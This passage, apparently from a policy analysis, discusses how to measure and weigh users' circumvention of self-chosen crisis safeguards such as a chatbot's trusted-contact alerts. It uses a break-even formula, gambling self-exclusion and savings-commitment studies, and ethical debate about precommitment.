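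Participants should be able to choose how they take part. Ajmani and colleagues asked for written accounts because writing is less likely than speaking to make people relive a trauma, and because a survey is easier to abandon than an interview. However, researchers can't ask follow-up questions in a written survey. Of the 30 BetStop interviews, 22 took place by phone, which suggests that many people prefer not to be on camera.

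The interviewer could start with a few open questions:

- What was happening on the day you set this up? The story may reveal pressure from someone else, as it might in Harriet's case.
- What did you hope it would prevent, and what didn't you mind it missing? This would help to identify people like Drew, for whom less harm was a success.
- Could you take me through that evening? People may mention a route that no list would include.
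- Did anything remind you of the safeguard? The trigger may be a warning, an email or a message from the contact.
- If a friend had asked you that night whether you wanted to keep it, what would you have said? What would you say now? The two answers help to separate a lapse from a change of mind.

Interviewers should not ask about suicide methods, and should describe routes around the safeguards only in general terms when they publish. Participants should see the topics in advance, as those in the Commission's groups did. The precautions for surveys and cohorts, such as optional questions and a clinician on call, also apply to interviews, and someone should check on each participant the next day. The Commission's peer facilitators met participants before and after the sessions. Peers could be valuable in interviews too, but some people would rather tell a stranger about a lapse, so participants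 should have a choice.

Payment should reflect the time and effort required. Ajmani and colleagues paid $50 for a survey that took about 45 minutes, and ACMA gave its interviewees vouchers worth 80 or 100 Australian dollars that could not be spent on gambling. Similarly, a chatbot study should not pay in chatbot credit. Participants should receive the full amount even if they stop early or have nothing dramatic to report, since otherwise they have a reason to continue when distressed or to embellish. With participants' permission, OpenAI could confirm that each had an accepted contact, which would exclude people who invented a safeguard for the money.

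### Who is never heard

Even a careful protocol will miss some people. Those still in crisis or in hospital may be too unwell to take part, and someone who has told nobody about a second account may not want to tell a researcher. Ajmani and colleagues excluded people under 18 for ethical reasons and interviewed organisers of youth charities instead. These organisers can describe what they have seen, but not what a teenager was thinking at the time. The study of teenagers' posts about Character.AI covered only posts in English.

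The most serious gap in interviews is that they leave out people who died. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people circumvent an alert during a suicidal crisis and four of them die. Researchers who interview 30 of the survivors could conclude that circumvention is fairly harmless because all 30 came through it, but every interviewee would be a survivor even if 40 of the 200 had died.

When a user has died, coroners' records and interviews with relatives can supply some of the missing information. Investigators may establish that the person had a trusted contact and used another app on the night they died, and a relative may know how the person felt about the arrangement. But nobody can ask the person a week later whether they would have wanted the safeguard to stay on. Researchers should report these deaths alongside the circumvention rate, with what is known about each, and should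 not guess which category each belongs in.

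## Using the estimate to decide whether a protection is worth keeping

Suppose that surveys, records and interviews together suggest that users circumvent a safeguard in 60% of crises. This result should be compared with what would happen to the same people in the same crises without the safeguard, rather than with a safeguard that nobody circumvents. The safeguard holds in 40% of crises, and without it these users would have no protection in any crisis.

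Whether 40% is worth having depends on how much good the safeguard does when it holds, what happens to the people who go elsewhere, and how it burdens everyone who has it. A randomised trial can estimate the overall effect on harm without measuring these factors separately. But it can't put a value on lost privacy, and most safeguards will never have a trial.

### The break-even rate

The calculation needs four quantities, each measured per crisis episode:

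- *b* is the harm averted when the safeguard holds.
- *d* is the extra harm when a user gets round the safeguard by moving somewhere less safe, compared with never having had it.
- *k* is the cost of false alarms, lost privacy and lost freedom, whether or not the safeguard holds.
- *c* is the circumvention rate.

The safeguard holds in a share 1 − *c* of episodes and fails in a share *c*, so:

net benefit = (1 − *c*) × *b* − *c* × *d* − *k*

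Setting this to zero and solving for *c* gives the break-even rate, above which the safeguard does more harm than good:

break-even rate = (*b* − *k*) ÷ (*b* + *d*)

With invented values of 10 for *b*, 2 for *d* and 3 for *k*, the break-even rate is 7 ÷ 12, or 58%. At a circumvention rate of 25%, the net benefit is 7.5 − 0.5 − 3 = 4 units per episode. At 60%, it is slightly negative.

Nobody can say exactly how many units of harm a lonely night or an unwanted alert is worth. Fortunately, the break-even rate depends only on the sizes of *k* and *d* relative to *b*. Someone who can say that the costs are "about a third of the benefit" can already use this table:

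| Cost *k* as a share of *b* | No extra harm from moving (*d* = 0) | *d* is a fifth of *b* | *d* equals *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 75% | 45% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 25% |

If *k* is larger than *b*, the break-even rate is negative, and the safeguard isn't worth having even if nobody gets around it. When people move somewhere safer, *d* is negative, which can raise the break-even rate. The man in the London case report said that a second chatbot suggested he speak to a doctor. If that were typical and *d* were −2, the break-even rate in the example would rise to 88%.

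The circumvention rate per crisis episode is the one to compare with the break-even rate. Using the rate among all enrolled users, which is usually much lower, would make almost any safeguard look good.

Estimating the safeguard's burden takes the same care, since people who never have a crisis also give up some privacy and may set off false alarms. In the invented example at the start, 1,000 enrolled users had 300 episodes in a year. Suppose the safeguard imposes a burden of 1 unit per episode, plus 0.6 units a year per enrolled user. The yearly burden totals 600 units, or 2 per episode, so *k* is 3. If the same 1,000 people had only 150 episodes, *k* would be 5 and the break-even rate would fall to 42%. A safeguard open to every adult can therefore be harder to justify than the same safeguard in a clinic, even if it works equally well in a crisis.

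### Obstacles that people can get round

The formula treats a circumvented safeguard as useless. That is often too harsh, because getting round something takes time, and some people feel differently by the time they have managed it. If *r* is the share of the benefit that survives circumvention, the break-even rate becomes:

(*b* − *k*) ÷ ((1 − *r*) × *b* + *d*)

If delay preserves 30% of the benefit, the threshold in the invented example is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%. A safeguard with a circumvention rate of 70% would then be worth keeping, although it would not be under the first formula.

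The strongest evidence that an imperfect obstacle can help comes from research on suicide. In England and Wales, one common means of suicide became steadily less available during the 1960s and early 1970s, for reasons unrelated to prevention, while others remained available. Annual suicides fell by about 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, which suggests that not everyone switched to another means. The criminologists Clarke and Mayhew, who described the episode in 1988, noted that suicide was rising in most other European countries over the same period.

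In 1978 the researcher Richard Seiden reported on 515 people whom others had stopped from attempting suicide at one site. About 94% of them were still alive or had died of natural causes. People who let themselves be stopped may have been more ambivalent than those who did not, so we can't attribute all of the survival to the interruption. But the result is evidence against the belief that someone who is stopped once will just find another way.

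Applying this to chatbots takes some care, because both cases concern obstacles that other people put between a person and a means of suicide, whereas Trusted Contact stands between a person and a secret conversation. If the possibility of an alert makes someone close the app and phone a friend, the delay has helped, but if it leaves them with nobody to talk to, it may have done harm. The suicide research makes it plausible that *r* is above zero for some safeguards, but the 30% is still an invented figure.

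### Why an average can mislead

So far we have assumed that *b* and *c* are the same for everyone, but the people in most danger may also be the most likely to get around a safeguard. There is some evidence of this in one of the Swedish gambling surveys, where self-excluders with more serious gambling problems were also more likely to have breached their bar.

The next example is hypothetical. In it, 90% of users have a fairly mild crisis and usually leave the safeguard alone. The other 10% have a dangerous crisis and nearly always circumvent the safeguard. Each user has one episode, *d* is 2 and *k* is 3.

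| Users | *b* | *c* | Break-even rate | Net benefit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at lower risk | 5 | 20% | 29% | 0.6 |
| 10% at higher risk | 55 | 90% | 91% | 0.7 |
| Averages put into the formula | 10 | 27% | 58% | 3.8 |
| True result for everyone | – | – | – | 0.6 |

The true benefit is about a sixth of what the averages suggest, because more than half of the harm the safeguard could prevent is in the higher-risk group, where it rarely holds. If *k* were 4 instead of 3, the safeguard would do slightly more harm than good in both groups, but the averages would still give a clear benefit of 2.8.

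The safeguard is still worth keeping for people at higher risk, even though they circumvent it 90% of the time. That is just below their break-even rate, because the safeguard does so much good on the few occasions when it holds. Improving it also matters most for this group. Preventing one circumvention gains *b* and avoids *d*, which is worth 57 units in the higher-risk group and 7 in the other. A company that can afford to improve only one thing should probably find out why people in the most dangerous crises leave.

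To do any of this, researchers have to report circumvention separately for people at different levels of risk, grouping them by something recorded before the crisis, such as past episodes. Grouping people by how bad the crisis turned out to be would confuse their risk with the effect of the safeguard.

In a savings experiment in the Philippines, a good average hid a majority who did badly. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, had a bank offer a new account to a random half of 913 people in low-income areas. Those who accepted chose a savings goal, a schedule of regular deposits, and a penalty they would pay to charity if they fell three deposits behind. By their goal dates, people offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more at the bank than a comparison group. This result is impressive because the average includes everyone who turned the account down.

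But only 27% (114 clients) had accepted, and 63 of them (55%) defaulted. The penalties ran from 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. For 31 of the 63, the penalty took everything they had put in. The clients who defaulted had tried to protect themselves from overspending and ended up with less money than if nobody had offered them the account.

Bad luck does not seem to explain the defaults. About 31% of clients stopped right after the opening deposit, whereas people in the study reported emergencies at a rate of only about 3% a week. John thinks many clients underestimated how strong a commitment they would need. Four fifths had picked the lowest penalty allowed, which hurt but was too small to make them save. Household conflict may also have caused some defaults, since clients with less say over family money defaulted more often.

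The total gains may still have outweighed the losses. John calculates that the 51 successful clients could have covered all the penalties for 223 pesos each, about 8% of their average savings goal. They did not do so, and a person deciding whether to sign up needs to know the chance of being among the losers. People could at least learn from the experience, since 71% of those who defaulted declined to order the account again.

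Clients who defaulted on their savings plans did not circumvent them, because they paid the penalty as agreed. Their losses resemble *d* in the formula, the extra harm when a commitment fails to hold. Trusted Contact takes no money, but someone who hides a crisis from a friend and is found out may lose some of that friend's trust. A person who is well may choose a weak safeguard because the strength of a later urge is hard to imagine, which is also why the savers chose a low penalty.

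The same experiment included a gentler account, which restricted withdrawals but did not require deposits. It raised average savings by about a third as much, and 79% of those who opened it never made another deposit, though they usually had less to lose. John suggests that stronger commitments may generally do more good on average but also more harm to the people they don't suit.

### Whose choice should count

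Even people who agreed about every fact could disagree about *k* and *c*. When Grace, the invented user who took a suicidal conversation to a rival's app, set up the safeguard, she wanted her contact to be alerted in a crisis, but on the night itself she did not. Some philosophers and lawyers would call her change of mind a lapse and say her earlier choice should govern. Others would say the choice she made during the crisis is the one to respect.

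The first view relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls precedent autonomy, which means carrying out a decision that a patient made in anticipation of the present circumstances, now that the patient cannot make one. This does not settle Grace's case, because many people in crisis can still make decisions, at least legally. In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, Standing and Lawlor offer a way to extend the view by arguing that competence comes in degrees. A patient who refuses treatment may be competent enough to pass the usual test but less competent than when they signed an agreement asking doctors to overrule the refusal. Standing and Lawlor limit the argument to people with severe recurring illness who have relapsed before and therefore know what they are guarding against.

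The political theorist Jon Elster proposed a test for which of a person's conflicting selves is authentic, which the economist Thomas Schelling describes in a footnote to a lecture (Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*). Typically, one self plans ahead and tries to limit what the other can do, while the other thinks only of the current episode. Elster considers the planner authentic. This fits Ana, who wanted her sister as her contact except on one bad night. It fits Farid less well, because someone who sets up a second account in advance is planning too. Schelling allows that both selves sometimes act strategically, but thinks such cases are perhaps rarer.

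In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) also discusses the traditional claim that people bind themselves when calm to prevent emotional decisions later. But some BetStop registrants signed up while furious after a loss.

Schelling was sceptical that anyone could identify a person's authentic self. He began with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises his wound. At first he thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove, since he would give them only after the pain had ended, when nobody could ask the self who had felt it.

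This is a difficulty for the rule used here, which is to ask people after a crisis whether they still wanted the safeguard. The rule relies on the judgment of someone who has recovered and may have forgotten how bad the crisis was. It is still the most practical rule available, but it is biased towards the earlier choice, and anyone who reports a circumvention rate based on it should disclose that bias.

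Schelling also considered someone who asks at night for their life to end and is relieved at midday that nobody took the request seriously. He argued that both selves may be authentic. Somebody still has to decide whose request to grant, which means weighing how likely and how bad each possible mistake is. In a suicidal crisis, this usually favours the earlier choice, because death is irreversible and most people can recover from an unwanted message to a sister. The balance changes if the contact is violent. For quiet hours, the worst mistakes on either side are small, so there is little reason to overrule someone who wants to keep typing at midnight.

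The strongest arguments for putting a person's present wishes ahead of their earlier ones come from medical law, particularly on dementia. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has long been wary of letting people bind their later selves. In *Precommitment* (2003), she called the idea seductive but misguided as a way to secure a dignified death. In *Advance Care Planning*, she gives three reasons to limit directives about life with dementia: people face barriers to making an informed choice, they poorly predict what their lives will be like, and following the directive may harm the person who now has the condition. She also warns of discrimination against the later self.

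Most chatbot users recover from a crisis and can then say what they think of the arrangement, whereas patients with advanced dementia never return to confirm or cancel a directive. But both groups have to predict how they will feel in a state they may never have experienced. Someone who has never been suicidal may have little idea whether an alert would feel like rescue or betrayal, so their earlier choice is weaker evidence than that of someone who has been suicidal before.

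A more general objection is that autonomy includes the freedom to change one's plans. According to *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, the theorist Brock calls precommitment a "tyranny of the present" and thinks it impermissible when nothing is wrong with the later decision. The article itself finds no decisive objection to precommitment. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting autonomy requires honouring only the desires a person has now. Even on that view, Grace might have wanted both to keep her contact in general and, at the same time, to keep this one conversation secret.

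Much therefore depends on whether the crisis has impaired the person's judgement, which is hard to establish. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the survey by Gergel and colleagues, describes this as the main concern about such directives, since they are meant to take effect early in an episode. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that these agreements usually apply when the patient is most likely legally competent. Impairment is harder for a chatbot company to judge than for a clinician, because the company has only some text and cannot examine the person.

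The two views lead to different numbers in the formula. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people get round a safeguard in 50 of 100 crisis episodes, and that in 20 of those 50 they had already decided they no longer wanted it. Someone who gives authority to the earlier choice counts all 50 and sees little harm in frustrating a wish that arose in the crisis. Someone who gives authority to the person's present choice treats the 20 as changes of mind and excludes them, which leaves 30 circumventions in 80 episodes. But they also count it as a real harm when a safeguard pressures people who don't want it at the time.

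| Whose choice has authority | *c* | *k* | Break-even rate | Net benefit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier person's | 50% | 2 | 67% | 2.0 |
| The present person's | 38% | 5 | 42% | 0.5 |

The second view gives a lower circumvention rate and a weaker case for the safeguard. A company could therefore mislead people by combining the low *c* from one view with the low *k* from the other. That would give a net benefit of 3.5, which neither side would accept.

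How much the two views differ depends on how much the safeguard restricts people. A user can remove a trusted contact at any time, so even someone who cares a great deal about freedom would see little loss of it. If removal took a week, whether the feature should exist could depend on which view we take.

Both sides should worry about the loss of freedom when other people coerce someone into "voluntary" self-restriction, the objection that most impressed Schelling. Once a safeguard exists, a partner, parent or employer can demand that a person switch it on. Some people who later get around it will be escaping a restriction they never wanted, and researchers who count them as circumventing their own safeguard will blame the wrong person.

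### Removal, redesign or no change

A high rate is a reason to remove a safeguard only if it exceeds the break-even rate and no affordable change would bring it back below. Both conditions should hold for each large group of users, since removing a feature also takes it away from those it suits. If only some groups are above their break-even rates, it would be better to stop recommending the safeguard to them and leave it available. A company that removes a safeguard should tell users well in advance, because someone who wrongly believes that a friend will be alerted in a crisis is worse off than someone who never had the feature.

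The right response to a high circumvention rate is often to leave the safeguard as it is. Most of the BetStop interviewees who still gambled in other ways felt better off for having joined. A safeguard can be worth keeping even at a rate of 80% or 90% if it has few drawbacks and people who leave come to no extra harm.

Redesign is the option between these two. The obvious aim is to lower *c*, but making a safeguard harder to get round usually affects the other quantities too. The numbers in this table are invented, and *b* is fixed at 10.

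| Version | *c* | *d* | *k* | Net benefit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present design | 60% | 2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Ten-minute delay before removal | 50% | 2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| One-week delay before removal | 40% | 5 | 5 | −1.0 |
| Cover across the large providers | 35% | 4 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Rival apps respond better to crises | 60% | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |

The options in the last two rows leave the circumvention rate at 60% but do about as much good as the best of the others, so a company with a target for reducing circumvention would probably overlook them.

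A delay is the oldest of these ideas. Schelling thought that mandatory delay was the law's chief protection against impulsive decisions. It works when an impulse lasts long enough for someone to act on it but passes before the wait ends. Under the table's invented values, the one-week delay lowers circumvention further but still makes things worse, because people who can't switch the safeguard off go somewhere less safe and everyone loses more freedom. People who say their contact is unsafe should be able to skip any delay, both in a trial and in everyday use.

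A protection that worked across providers would deal with Grace's route. She could name her sister once, and the choice would apply to several chatbots. Gambling registers show that this is feasible when a regulator requires it, but people still find sites the registers don't cover. People who look for a chatbot without the protection may likewise end up with an obscure app that handles a crisis badly, which is why *d* rises in the table. The companies would also have to share that someone had asked for a suicide alert, which adds to *k*. A setting on the user's own phone that covered every chatbot app would avoid most of that sharing, but it would not apply on a friend's phone.

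A third approach is to layer several tools, so that a person who gets past one still faces another. In Britain, TalkBanStop combines a helpline run by the charity GamCare, the GAMSTOP register, and the Gamban software, which blocks gambling sites on a person's devices, including foreign sites that GAMSTOP can't reach. TalkBanStop (2026), an evaluation published in June, reports that 68% of participants in an online session found it "much easier" to cut down when they used more than one element, and another 20% "a bit easier".

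This is encouraging but weak evidence. The session's 55 participants were recruited through a survey of Gamban users, so they probably included few people who had given up on the software. Participants judged their own progress, and there was no comparison group using a single tool. They also described remaining gaps, such as foreign sites, cryptocurrency, betting shops, and the ability to remove the software from some devices. The evaluation recommends closing these gaps where possible, partly by making the software harder to remove.

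Extra layers also cause people to drop out during set-up. Helpline advisers sent 13,015 links to the free software in 2023–24, and 71% led to a sign-up. The rate fell to 53% the next year, which TalkBanStop says may be due to changes in how people obtained the free licence. Some participants asked to sign up for everything at once. An AI company that wanted users to set up a contact, quiet hours and a phone setting would do well to put all three on one screen.

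A second layer adds less if the people who circumvent the first can also circumvent it. Suppose people circumvent the first layer in half of all episodes, with *b* at 10, *d* at 2 and *k* at 3, for a net benefit of 1. A second layer raises *k* to 5. If it stops half of those who got past the first, *c* falls to 25% and the net benefit rises to 2. If it stops only a fifth of them, because anyone determined enough to beat one layer can usually beat the other, *c* falls to 40% and the net benefit drops to 0.2. Fewer people probably circumvent both layers when the layers are of different kinds, since someone who can defeat any piece of software may still answer a phone call from a friend.

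### When a better estimate is worth paying for

A more accurate circumvention rate is useful only if it could change a decision. When the decision is whether to keep a safeguard, the plausible range for *c* has to include the break-even rate. If the break-even rate is 58% and the evidence puts circumvention between 10% and 50% of crisis episodes, the safeguard should stay, and a large study that narrowed the range to between 28% and 32% wouldn't change that.

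The range has to include every circumvention rate that the evidence leaves plausible. Company records alone set no real upper limit on that rate, so a range based only on them will nearly always include the break-even rate.

When the range crosses the break-even rate, the company can estimate the value of knowing more. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, with the same invented values as before. Keeping the safeguard gains 2.2 units per episode at 40% and loses 2.6 at 80%. Without further evidence, keeping it would lose an average of 0.2 units per episode, so the company should remove it, for a gain of zero. If a study revealed the true rate, the company could keep the safeguard only if the rate were 40%, for an average gain of 1.1 units per episode. With 300 episodes a year, the study would be worth up to 330 units for each year that the decision lasts.

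Real studies are sometimes wrong. If the study found the right rate only three times in four, the average gain would fall to 0.5 units per episode. The study would be worth nothing if the company had already decided to keep the feature to protect its reputation.

Each redesign has its own threshold, which can be much lower. In the table above, the ten-minute delay prevents a sixth of circumventions and adds 0.2 to *k*. Each prevented circumvention is worth 12 units, so the delay is worth adding if *c* is above 10%. A company that is sure *c* is above 10%, and confident about what the delay does, can introduce it without knowing whether *c* is 30% or 70%.

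The break-even rate is uncertain too, since it depends on guesses about *b*, *d* and *k*. If *k* could be anywhere from 1 to 5, the break-even rate in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so even a perfect measurement showing 55% circumvention wouldn't settle whether to keep the protection. It might then be easier to improve the guesses. OpenAI could send users and contacts a short questionnaire some weeks after an alert, asking whether it was a false alarm and whether they were glad of it. This wouldn't require tracking Grace across two companies' apps.
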